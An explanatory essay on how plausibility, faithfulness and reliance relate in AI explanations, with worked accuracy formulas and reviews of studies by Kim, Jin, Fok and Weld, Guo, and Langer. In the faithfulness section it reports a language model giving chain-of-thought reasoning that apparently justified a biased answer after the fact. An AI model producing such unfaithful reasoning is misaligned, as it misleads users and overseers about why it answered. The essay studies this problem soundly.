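# Do plausible explanations make people more accurate?

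## What plausibility and task accuracy measure

AI systems often give reasons for their advice. A chatbot may add a paragraph of supporting detail to its answer, and a program that classifies X-rays may colour the part of the image that most influenced its output. Researchers call these additions explanations and evaluate them in several ways. One measure is plausibility, which is how convincing or sensible an explanation seems to the person who sees it. Another is the explanation's effect on task accuracy, which is the share of that person's final decisions that match a known correct answer.

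Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans. The chatbot says yes and explains that gorillas have a much higher hair density. She rates the explanation 6 out of 7 for how well it justifies the answer, and she answers "yes" herself. The correct answer is no. The two species have a similar density of hair, and gorillas look hairier only because their hair is coarser and more prominent. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used this question and wrong answer in an experiment on how people use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. To prepare the material, they asked ChatGPT to explain why "no" was correct and also why "yes" was correct, and it wrote a fluent paragraph both times.

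So the explanation scores 6 out of 7 for plausibility, which measures her opinion of the text, and her decision scores 0 for accuracy, which measures whether it matches the facts about gorillas.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) illustrates three forms of explanation with one fact-checking item, a claim about where the Rodney King riots took place. A feature attribution marks which parts of the input counted for or against an output, such as the words "Los Angeles County" in the evidence. A rationale is a written explanation given to support an answer, like the gorilla paragraph. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text a language model produces before its answer. Experimenters sometimes add a placebic explanation as a control, which has the form of an explanation but contains no information relevant to the decision. An example is "the answer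 is yes because the system analysed the question and selected yes".

### Plausibility: ratings and overlap

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans. Their *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that this definition applies whether or not the system's output is correct, so a wrong answer can have a plausible explanation. The second article also treats persuasion as an aim of whoever supplies the explanation. The recipient wants to understand how the output came about and has no interest in being persuaded of it, even when it is right.

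Researchers can measure plausibility directly by asking readers for a rating. Kim and colleagues, who called the chatbot in their study Theta, had participants rate the statement "Theta's response offers good justification for its answer" from 1 to 7. Other researchers ask about clarity, coherence or helpfulness. But a helpfulness rating is still an opinion, and someone who reports that an explanation helped her may have answered wrongly because of it.

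The indirect way is to compare the explanation with one that people produced. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which human annotators had marked the passages that support the correct answer. (They call these marked passages rationales too, so the word has a second sense in this literature.) A program then counts how many words the system's highlights share with the human markings. Take the sentence "Gorilla hair is longer and coarser, but the density of hair follicles is similar in both species". An annotator marks the last ten words, from "the density" onwards, and a system highlights six: "density of hair follicles is similar". The scores are:

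- Intersection over union, the number of shared words divided by the number of words that either side marked: 6/10 = 0.6.
- Precision, the share of the system's words that the annotator also marked: 6/6 = 1.
- Recall, the share of the annotator's words that the system also marked: 6/10 = 0.6.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 1 × 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75.

DeYoung and colleagues count a highlight as a match when intersection over union exceeds 0.5, so this one passes. If the system had highlighted "coarser, but the density of hair follicles" instead, the two highlights would share five of the twelve words marked in either one, or 0.42, and the system's highlight would fail. People do not fully agree on what to mark. On a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, individual annotators' markings had an average F1 of about 0.62 against the majority of three, which gives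 a rough idea of a good score.

The calculation doesn't use the system's answer, so a system could highlight those six words, answer "yes" anyway, and still score 0.75.

For written rationales, the equivalent measure is similarity to a reason that a person wrote. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, compute it with BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's representations of their words. The two measures of plausibility can give different results because annotators usually know the right answer when they write or mark support for it, whereas a person taking advice usually does not. The gorilla paragraph would probably score worse against a human-written reason for "no" than the paragraph for "no" would, yet our reader gave it a 6. A claim that an explanation is plausible is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which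 measure was used.

### Task accuracy and explanation utility

Measuring task accuracy requires a known correct answer. The gorilla question has one, and so does a diagnosis once the laboratory reports the biopsy result, but the question of whether an essay is good does not.

Explanation utility is how much showing the explanation changes task accuracy. Researchers can't measure it from a single case, because they don't know what the woman would have answered if she had seen only the word "yes". They therefore randomly assign people to get no help, the system's answer alone, or the answer with its explanation, and then compare the groups' average accuracy.

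Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give the formal version, which they call the behavioural value of explanation:

behavioural value = B − B₀

B is the average score of people who see the case, the system's prediction and the explanation, and B₀ is the average score of people who see the same case and prediction without the explanation. The score can weigh errors unequally. In the paper's example of a physician deciding on a biopsy, a biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if the patient is healthy, and doing no biopsy scores something in between. The behavioural value can be negative, and it equals the explanation utility if every right decision scores 1 and every wrong one 0.

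The measured effect of an explanation depends on the baseline. Suppose people get 60 per cent of questions right with no help, 72 per cent with the answer only, and 70 per cent with the answer and an explanation. The answer and explanation together raise accuracy by 10 points, but adding the explanation to the answer lowers it by 2. Without the answer-only condition, researchers would find only the 10-point gain and might credit the explanation with a gain that came from the answer.

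Joshi and colleagues instead have each person answer a question alone, then read a rationale and answer again. They call the rationale useful if a wrong answer becomes right, not useful if the second answer is wrong, and "unsure" if both answers are right. One of their "not useful" examples asks whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. The correct answer is no, but the rationale gives a plausible-sounding description of Atkins as a musician who has recorded with 50 Cent and has a reputation as a good friend. Because people first answer without help, any gain in accuracy includes the effect of whatever the rationale reveals about the system's answer. The "not useful" category also combines people who were wrong both times with people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one because of the rationale.

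### Faithfulness

Neither plausibility nor utility measures faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Kim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's explanation typically describes why an answer is correct, which may not be why the model gave it. Their gorilla paragraph is an extreme case, since the "yes" came from the researchers' prompt and not from hair density.

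Plausible but unfaithful explanations also occur without such prompting. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and answered no. In a separate session, they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river. By the same reasoning the answer is yes, but the model wrote that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents, and again answered no. Either trace alone would seem plausible, but together they suggest that something other than the stated geography led the model to answer no. The evidence is indirect, because rewording the question might also change which facts the model recalls.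 Arcuschin and colleagues consider that possibility but think it more likely that the model was biased towards an answer and justified it afterwards.

An explanation can be faithful but implausible. The test images in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) show items of clothing against busy backgrounds, and in one version a coloured square in the upper-left corner tends to go with the type of garment. A model can learn to classify by the square. A faithful heat map of that model would be bright in the corner and dark over the garment. Dembinsky and colleagues judge plausibility by how much the map overlaps with the outline of the garment, and here the overlap would be close to zero. A viewer who wanted to know why the picture shows a coat would find the map baffling, but an engineer looking for faults in the model would find it very useful.

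An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its output is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights don't reflect how the system works, but users would still do better with them, because they would accept the output when the highlights looked sensible and doubt it when they saw punctuation highlighted. Better decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful. High ratings don't either, because people who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

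### Reliance and related terms

Reliance is how often a person's final decision follows the advice, regardless of how much they say they trust it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A person may distrust a system and follow it anyway because they have nothing better. Overreliance is following wrong advice, as the woman with the gorilla question did, and underreliance is rejecting right advice.

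Many experimenters ask for a first answer before they show the advice. The table applies this to the gorilla question, where "no" is correct.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Overreliance: a right answer gave way to a wrong one |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Overreliance by the usual count, though the answer did not change |
| No | Yes | No | Correct rejection of wrong advice |
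| Yes | No | No | Correct acceptance of right advice |
| Yes | No | Yes | Underreliance |

An experimenter who records only final answers cannot tell the first two rows apart. We have the same problem with our reader, who may already have believed that gorillas are hairier. Raees and Papangelis report that some researchers therefore count only cases where a person's first answer differs from the advice.

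Discrimination is the ability to accept right advice more often than wrong advice, and observing it takes more than one question. Suppose two people each answer twenty questions, with right advice on ten and wrong advice on the other ten. The first accepts nine pieces of right advice and nine of wrong advice, so her reliance is 90 per cent but she shows no discrimination. The second accepts nine pieces of right advice and three of wrong advice. He relies on the system less but answers more questions correctly, because task accuracy depends on how often people accept right and wrong advice and on how often the advice is right.

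Complementary performance is a stricter standard, which requires a person and an AI system together to be more accurate than either alone. If the person alone gets 60 per cent right, the system alone 75 and the two together 72, the system has helped the person, but the pair is still less accurate than the system alone. Complementary performance would require a joint score above 75. On questions the system gets wrong, like the gorilla one, the pair can only do better than the system if the person rejects its answer.

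Simulatability is how well a person can predict a system's output after seeing its explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test of it called forward simulation, in which people get the input and the explanation, without access to the model, and guess the model's output. A person who read only that gorillas have a far higher hair density than humans would guess that the chatbot answered "yes". That correct guess counts as a success for simulatability even though "yes" is the wrong answer to the question.

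### Why people expected plausibility and accuracy to go together

It was reasonable to expect plausible explanations to make people more accurate, because among competent and honest speakers the quality of an explanation is evidence about the answer. A good mechanic can name the part that is keeping a car from starting and explain how its failure would produce the symptoms. Her answer and her explanation come from the same knowledge, so when one is good the other usually is too. Someone who does not know the answer tends to be vague or contradict himself, and if he is honest he admits that he is guessing.

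A convincing reason can be evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a group of advisers is right 70 per cent of the time, and gives convincing reasons for 90 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 63 right ones and 9 wrong ones would come with a convincing reason. Hearing a convincing reason would therefore raise the chance that the answer is right from 70 per cent to 87.5 per cent (63 out of 72).

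Designers of AI systems hoped for the same effect. According to Kim and colleagues, the usual argument for explanations was that they would give users clues about whether an output is reliable, and some researchers argued that users would catch wrong answers by reading the reasons for them. Psychologists have found that people seek explanations unprompted, prefer longer and more detailed ones, and let them guide later judgements. These habits work well with the mechanic because her wrong answers mostly come with worse reasons (the gap between 90 and 30 per cent in the invented numbers).

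## Why a convincing explanation need not improve decisions

In the example of the advisers, a convincing reason was good evidence that the advice was right because the advisers seldom had one when they were wrong. A convincing reason is little evidence when it comes from a system that can justify its errors nearly as well as its correct answers. The system's explanations may still persuade people to accept its advice, but they do so whether the advice is right or wrong, so the effect on accuracy depends on how much of the advice is right.

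### Accepting right and wrong advice

Take a task with two possible answers, such as yes and no. Let p be the share of the advice that is right, r the share of right advice that people accept, and w the share of wrong advice that they accept. People can reach the correct answer by accepting right advice or by rejecting wrong advice, since rejecting one of two options means choosing the other. So:

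accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)·(1 − w)

Suppose advice is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), and people accept 80% of right advice (r = 0.80) and 60% of wrong advice (w = 0.60). Out of 100 decisions, they accept right advice in 56 of 70 cases and reject wrong advice in 12 of 30. They therefore make 68 correct decisions, an accuracy of 0.68.

An explanation that changes r by Δr and w by Δw changes accuracy by p·Δr − (1 − p)·Δw, so it helps only if p·Δr exceeds (1 − p)·Δw. If both rates rise by 0.10, people gain seven correct decisions in 100 and lose three, which brings accuracy to 0.72. A more persuasive explanation might make people follow the advice even more often, raising r by 0.10 and w by 0.25. They would then gain the same seven correct decisions but lose 7.5, and accuracy would fall to 0.675.

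The table repeats the calculation for advice of different quality. The fourth row adds an explanation that exposes some of the system's errors but does not lead people to accept more of its correct answers.

| Acceptance of right and wrong advice | 50% of advice right | 70% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (r = 0.80, w = 0.60) | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Both rates rise by 0.10 (0.90, 0.70) | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
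| Acceptance of wrong advice rises more (0.90, 0.85) | 0.525 | 0.675 | 0.825 |
| People catch more errors (0.80, 0.40) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| People accept everything (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Experimenters have a good reason to show people more wrong advice than they would meet in daily use, because they need it to estimate w. But if half the advice is wrong, a ten-point rise in both rates leaves accuracy unchanged, while the same rise would add eight points for users of a system that is right 90 per cent of the time. The explanation in the third row lowers accuracy by 7.5 points in the balanced experiment and raises it by 6.5 points with the better system, breaking even when p is about 0.71. So an explanation that lowers accuracy in a balanced experiment may not do so in practice, and one that does no harm there could still do harm with a worse system. If the experimenters report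 r and w, anyone can recalculate the result for a different p, although the rates may themselves depend on p. For example, people who have caught a system in several errors probably accept less of its later advice.

When people accept everything, r and w are both 1 and accuracy equals p. With p = 0.7 that is 0.70, two points better than people did when they weighed the advice without an explanation. So persuasion alone can help people who reject too much, but complete persuasion only brings them to the system's own accuracy. To do better than the system, they must reject more pieces of wrong advice than of right advice. It is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether an explanation helps people catch errors. In the 90 per cent column, the explanation that does so gives an accuracy of 0.78, lower than the 0.84 for the one that merely persuades, and accepting everything beats both.

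These figures weight all errors equally. If accepting wrong advice is three times as bad as rejecting right advice, an equal rise in both acceptance rates can do more harm than good. At p = 0.7, a rise of 0.10 in each means that, for every 100 pieces of advice, people accept seven more that are right and three more that are wrong. Those three count as nine, which outweighs the gain of seven.

### How far a convincing reason should move belief

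The same problem appears when a person uses a convincing reason to judge whether an answer is right. Suppose again that the advisers are right 70 per cent of the time and give convincing reasons for 90 per cent of their right answers, but now also for 80 per cent of their wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 63 right ones and 24 wrong ones come with a convincing reason. The chance that such an answer is right is 63/87, or about 0.72, barely more than the 0.70 before the person read the reason. When only 30 per cent of wrong answers had convincing reasons, it was 0.875.

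Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general result:

odds after = odds before × (share of right answers with a convincing reason ÷ share of wrong answers with one)

The odds start at 7 to 3. The last term is 1.125 here, compared with 3 in the first version of the example. If a system can write a convincing case for anything, the last term is 1, and the reader should not change her mind, however good the text is. The gorilla question came close to this, since ChatGPT wrote a fluent paragraph for either answer.

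An unconvincing reason is somewhat more informative here. Seven right answers and six wrong ones lack a convincing reason, so the chance that such an answer is right drops to 0.54. That is still above one half, so a person with no knowledge of her own should accept these answers too. If she accepts only the answers with convincing reasons, she gets 63 + 6 = 69 right out of 100, one fewer than if she ignored the reasons and accepted everything. A weak cue can thus lower accuracy when people treat it as a strong one. It can also help if she knows something about the subject and needs only a little more evidence to change her decision.

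Accepting an answer with a 0.54 chance of being right is the better choice, yet 46 per cent of the time it will count as overreliance. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object to judging reliance by its outcome, which they call the outcome-graded standard. Under that standard, a patient who consults the best doctor in the world and has an unlucky result has relied on the doctor inappropriately. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when a person accepts advice from a system she can expect to outperform her on the case at hand, a standard they call strategy-graded.

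### Discrimination and willingness to accept

A person's r and w can change because their sensitivity or their response bias changes, and signal detection theory separates the two. Psychologists developed the theory for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, where a listener who says "yes" more often catches more tones but also reports more that weren't there. Sensitivity is how well the listener can tell signal from noise, and response bias is the tendency to say yes or no regardless. When the task is judging advice, right advice is the signal, r is the hit rate and w is the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity is then what we have called discrimination, and response bias is the person's general willingness to accept advice. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) applies both measures to the explanations that accompany product recommendations.

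In the standard model, each piece of advice leaves a person with some degree of conviction, and she accepts it if her conviction exceeds a threshold. Conviction follows a bell curve for right advice and another of the same width for wrong advice. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, measures discrimination:

d′ = z(r) − z(w)

Here z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. For r = 0.80 and w = 0.60, d′ is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. An explanation that makes all advice feel more convincing shifts both curves by the same amount, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold and leaves d′ unchanged. If such an explanation raises r to 0.90, w rises to about 0.76. Accuracy then rises from 0.68 to 0.70 when 70 per cent of the advice is right, but falls from 0.60 to 0.57 when half of it is. On this model, the equal rise of 0.10 in both rates was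 a slight improvement in discrimination (d′ = 0.76), and the explanation that raised w by 0.25 made discrimination much worse (d′ = 0.25).

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used a model of this kind to analyse ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfake videos. The AI systems were right 77 per cent of the time. People first disagreed with the system in about a third of cases, and they then switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. They could tell right advice from wrong to some degree, but they mostly kept their first answer. Taking these averages at face value, out of every 100 cases there were 21 disagreements in which the system was right and 13 in which it was wrong. People ended up right in about 17 or 18 of those 34 cases, and would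 have been right in 21 if they had always switched. So in these data, even an explanation that persuaded people to switch whether the advice was right or wrong would have improved accuracy.

Berger and colleagues also tested a procedure in which a person and the system answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the system's answer breaks the tie. Nobody has to judge the system's advice. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the advice. It was also more accurate in 11 of 16 further conditions in which people received the advice with an explanation. It was less accurate in three, all of which involved detecting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51.1 per cent of the time and made poor tie-breakers.

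### Lovely and likely explanations

People may find an explanation convincing because it would help them understand something if it were true, even when it is unlikely to be true. The philosopher Peter Lipton (2000) separated these two qualities in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, which discusses the theory that scientists accept whichever hypothesis would, if true, best explain their evidence. "Best" could mean the likeliest explanation, or it could mean the loveliest, the one that would provide the most understanding if it were correct. Someone who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" gives an explanation that is very likely but not at all lovely. The explanation in the gorilla paragraph is lovely but unlikely, since a much higher hair density would neatly explain why gorillas look so hairy if they did have it.

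A person who rates an explanation as a good justification could be thinking of its loveliness or its likeliness. Lipton argued that scientists judge a hypothesis likely because it is lovely. He listed scope, precision, a mechanism, unification and simplicity among the features that make an explanation lovely. He wrote that defending this theory requires identifying these features properly, showing that they match what scientists judge to be likely, and showing that they guide the judgement rather than merely accompany it. He thought the match was good but imperfect. Even a perfect match would not show that scientists' judgements tend to be true, which is a separate problem that goes back to David Hume.

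A detailed mechanism gives more understanding than a vague remark, but it also contains more claims, any of which could be false. For example, "gorillas have denser hair because they need insulation" can't be more probable than "gorillas have denser hair."

Scientists also compare rival explanations and test them, a safeguard that people taking advice usually lack. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why so many women in one of his hospital's two maternity wards died of childbed fever. He set aside overcrowding and poor diet as possible causes because they did not differ between the wards. Medical students who came straight from autopsies examined women only in the ward with more deaths, and when he had the students disinfect their hands, the difference in deaths disappeared. A chatbot's user typically gets one explanation, for an answer the system has already chosen,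 and doesn't see the best case for the other answer.

Lipton used Semmelweis to illustrate contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing happened rather than another by citing something that made the difference between them. "Gorillas look much hairier than people" doesn't give such a reason for answering "yes", because they would look hairier whether they had more hairs or only coarser ones. A reader who only asks whether the explanation makes sense probably won't notice this, but might by asking what would be true if the answer were "no".

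### The case against plausibility as a criterion

Researchers who develop explanation methods have nonetheless relied heavily on plausibility to evaluate them. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new methods for explainable AI (XAI). Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common criterion.

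Jin and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to use plausibility as a criterion for evaluating or optimising explanation methods, and their wording grew stronger as they revised the article. In an earlier version they "do not recommend" the practice. In a later one they call it unscientific and unethical and urge the field to stop. Their practical advice changed less. In both versions they allow researchers to use plausibility as an intermediate measure, provided they check how well it tracks something users need, such as the correctness of the answer.

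Jin and colleagues mainly argue that an explanation method should show how the model reached its output, including when the model was wrong, so a human-written explanation is the wrong standard for it. If developers choose the method whose explanations look most human, they also choose sensible-looking explanations for the model's errors, which Jin and colleagues call misleading explanations.

They add a mathematical argument about complementary performance. Let h be the person's accuracy when she works alone, and suppose that whenever she rejects the advice she falls back on her own answer. Then:

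accuracy = p·r + h·[p·(1 − r) + (1 − p)·(1 − w)]

This formula differs from the two-option one because rejecting wrong advice no longer guarantees a right answer. Suppose people accept advice according to how plausible the explanation is, and plausibility is unrelated to correctness. Then r and w both equal a, and the formula reduces to a·p + (1 − a)·h. This is a weighted average of the system's accuracy and the person's, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. Complementary performance requires r to exceed w by a margin that depends on p and h. For example, with p = 0.70, h = 0.60 and w = 0.60, r must be above about 0.74.

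The proof assumes that the person has the same chance of being right on every case, which is seldom true. Suppose she knows 40 per cent of the answers for certain and guesses the others from two options, so that h = 0.70. If she follows a system that is also right 70 per cent of the time, but follows it only when she would otherwise guess, she gets 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82 of the questions right. This is more than she or the system would get right alone, and she has not read any explanation. The theorem does establish that plausibility adds nothing to this gain when it is unrelated to correctness.

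The first of two datasets accompanying the argument comes from 35 neurosurgeons, who each graded 25 brain scans as showing a high-grade or low-grade tumour, then saw an AI system's grade with a heat map and made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when the final decision agreed with the system and 3.82 when it didn't. After adjusting for how easy each scan was, Jin and colleagues estimate that a rating above 5 raised the chance of agreement from 0.77 to 0.94. This fits the idea that plausibility increases acceptance. But surgeons who already agreed with the system may have rated its heat map higher for that reason, and the analysis does not separate right advice from wrong, so we can't tell whether r or w rose more.

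The second set compares 16 methods of producing heat maps for five similar models that grade brain tumours. Methods with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.84. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because all 16 methods explained the same predictions, and Jin and colleagues counted an explanation as misleading when its plausibility exceeded the model's probability for the correct grade by more than 0.75. A method that scores higher on plausibility will therefore almost automatically have more explanations that meet this definition. The result illustrates the danger of choosing methods by plausibility, but it doesn't measure how often anyone was misled.

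Plausibility can still help people understand an explanation, which they must do before they can use it. Jin and colleagues grant this and give the example of a program that tells bees from flies. Viewers learn nothing if the program highlights a patch of the picture they can't connect with either insect, but they can follow the step from the highlight to the answer if it marks features they would look at themselves. A few words describing the highlighted area can make an implausible highlight understandable too. Jin and colleagues conclude that plausible features are sufficient for understanding but not necessary, and that developers who optimise for plausibility may neglect other ways to make explanations understandable. Even when a reader understands how an answer follows from certain features, the answer may be wrong. She may also think she has understood a text just because it is easy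 to read.

Plausibility can even help people catch errors. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlighted punctuation whenever it was wrong, so people could recognize its mistakes by the odd highlights. Before releasing a real system, developers can measure whether its highlights look odd when it errs.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld propose that an explanation helps a person decide to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. Their main example is the task of judging whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. If a system only outputs "yes", she must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer science has many problems of this type, where finding a solution takes very long but checking one is quick, such as colouring a map-like network with three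 colours so that no neighbours match.

How an explanation looks matters less than what it lets a person do. Fok and Weld compare two systems that both highlight text. One answers where Albert Einstein was born and highlights a sentence from a trusted source stating that he was born in Ulm, which is enough to confirm the answer. The other classifies a film review as positive and highlights the writer's praise for the special effects and the theme, but the writer later calls the film terrible. These highlights are plausible and may have driven the output, yet anyone who wants to check the answer has to read the whole review.

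Noticing a bad explanation doesn't always help. The system's answer may be right even though its reason is wrong, and the person may then reject a correct answer. At best, she has to solve the problem herself, as she would have without the system.

Verification can help even when a system is poor, because it separates right advice from wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a system that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10 per cent of the time, with explanations that let users recognise every correct answer. A person who is 80 per cent accurate alone accepts those answers and does the rest herself, which makes her 82 per cent accurate overall (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80). If the explanations instead persuaded her to accept every answer, she would be 10 per cent accurate.

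Fok and Weld also accept that an explanation can help people check an answer without verifying it fully. Drawing 90 per cent of the path through a maze would still save effort, which may be enough for people to check answers they would otherwise take on trust. A drawn path that crosses a wall shows that this path is invalid, but not that the maze has no exit. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to the recommended exit won't help much, but that drawing the shortest path to each of the three would, because the person needs to see the alternatives, much as Semmelweis needed both wards. The person must also know enough to recognise a correct solution. Psychologists had already found that this condition applies in groups where one member tries to convince the others of the answer to a puzzle.

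As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published experiments. They judge that the explanation enabled verification in five of them, and all five produced complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 tasks did, and in those three people did as well with just the system's answer and its stated confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were published. "Enables verification" is also vague enough that a successful explanation can seem checkable in retrospect. A fairer test would have someone classify the explanations before the experiment.

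### An upper limit on what an explanation can add

Guo and colleagues, who supplied the formal definition of an explanation's effect on decisions, dispute that verifiability is the crucial property. They begin with an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how often every combination of evidence goes with every outcome, and who always takes the action with the best expected score. Let R stand for her average score with a given set of information. Their first result is:

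R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction)

The features are everything she can observe about the case, such as the X-ray or the text of a review. The explanation adds nothing because the method computes it from the features and the prediction, and anyone who has both could in principle work it out. If she has all the features that the system used, the prediction adds nothing either. So explanations can help only people who fall short of this ideal, and R(features) is the most that anyone could score with them. (The result would not apply to an explanation that brought in evidence from outside, such as a document that she had not seen.)

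Guo and colleagues measure the possible gain over the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows only how often each outcome occurs. In a biopsy example built from chest X-rays and hospital records, this gain was about 0.12, a quarter of the baseline score. It depends only on the task, so it is the same for all explanation methods. They also use the information already contained in people's unaided decisions as the baseline, which shows how much is left for an explanation to bring out. In the biopsy example, four common types of explanation contained little of this remaining information, so to be of much use they would have had to help the physician read the X-ray better.

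People fall short of the ideal in ways that explanations might remedy. Some miss relevant features, which a highlight may point out. Others have the right beliefs but choose carelessly, and an explanation may help them estimate whether the prediction is correct. But a person who knows nothing about the subject or the system has nothing to compare the explanation with, so it can help her only if it contains direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

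Guo and colleagues use this point to reply to Fok and Weld. They argue that verifiability and usefulness coincide only when the explanation itself reveals the correct answer. An explanation that reveals less can be more useful if it helps people make better use of what they know. For example, a note that the system is unreliable on blurred images doesn't prove any answer right or wrong, but a radiologist who reads it may rely on her own judgment for those images and be right more often. This is evidence against the claim that explanations are useful only for verification. It is weaker evidence against the version that treats this as a matter of degree, because Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes expose a serious flaw in the system without proving what the answer is.

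Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of two earlier experiments suggests that explanations can also raise accuracy by making people follow the system more often. In one experiment, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews, which they did barely better than chance when working alone. Adding heat maps of the influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and heat maps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7. Random highlights can't verify an answer or reveal anything about who wrote the review, so much of the gain probably came from people relying more on the system. In the other experiment, on whether book and beer reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. These explanations contained almost nothing that people's own decisions didn't already reflect, and Guo and colleagues note that the calculation would have predicted the disappointing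 result before anyone ran the study.

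## Psychological experiments on satisfying explanations

In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting words at random raised accuracy nearly as much as highlighting the influential ones. People may therefore respond partly to the presence of an explanation, whatever it contains. Psychologists had studied this decades earlier, without AI, by comparing informative explanations with ones that only sounded informative.

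### Empty reasons at the photocopier

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had an experimenter approach 120 adults about to use a copier at a New York university and ask to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush. A third group heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copier and so gave them no information. Langer and colleagues called this "placebic" information, and the placebic explanations in AI experiments take their name from it. The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

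| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Empty | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to any request that comes with a reason, and that they consider the reason only when agreeing would take some effort.

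For small favours, only five more people agreed when given an empty reason than when given none. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups, gives a p-value of 0.08. Langer and colleagues reached statistical significance by comparing both groups that heard a reason with the group that heard none. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, tested requests at copying machines again and found that people did attend to the content of the reason. They agreed less often when the asker didn't want to wait than when the asker felt ill, and two of her studies did not reproduce the original pattern. The original study is still far better known. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, counted 1,514 citations of it, many of them uncritical.

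The copier experiment measures compliance rather than accuracy, because letting a stranger go first is a courtesy with no correct answer. If the pattern is real, empty reasons should influence people most when they have little at stake.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can also feel that they understand something they can't explain. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) taught participants to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them. Afterwards, they rated their understanding of those four lower than before. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.

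Rozenblit and Keil named the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It is more specific than general overconfidence. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later article on the illusion, people overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes. People who try to name a capital find out at once whether they can, but they can picture a zipper's slider and teeth without ever noticing that they don't know how the slider forces the teeth together.

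People rating their own understanding may also be answering an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result, partly because "How does this work?" can mean either. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, found that self-ratings were more accurate when the instructions told people to think about the mechanism. Access to information may also make people overestimate their understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* proposes that people sometimes count information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system as their own knowledge.

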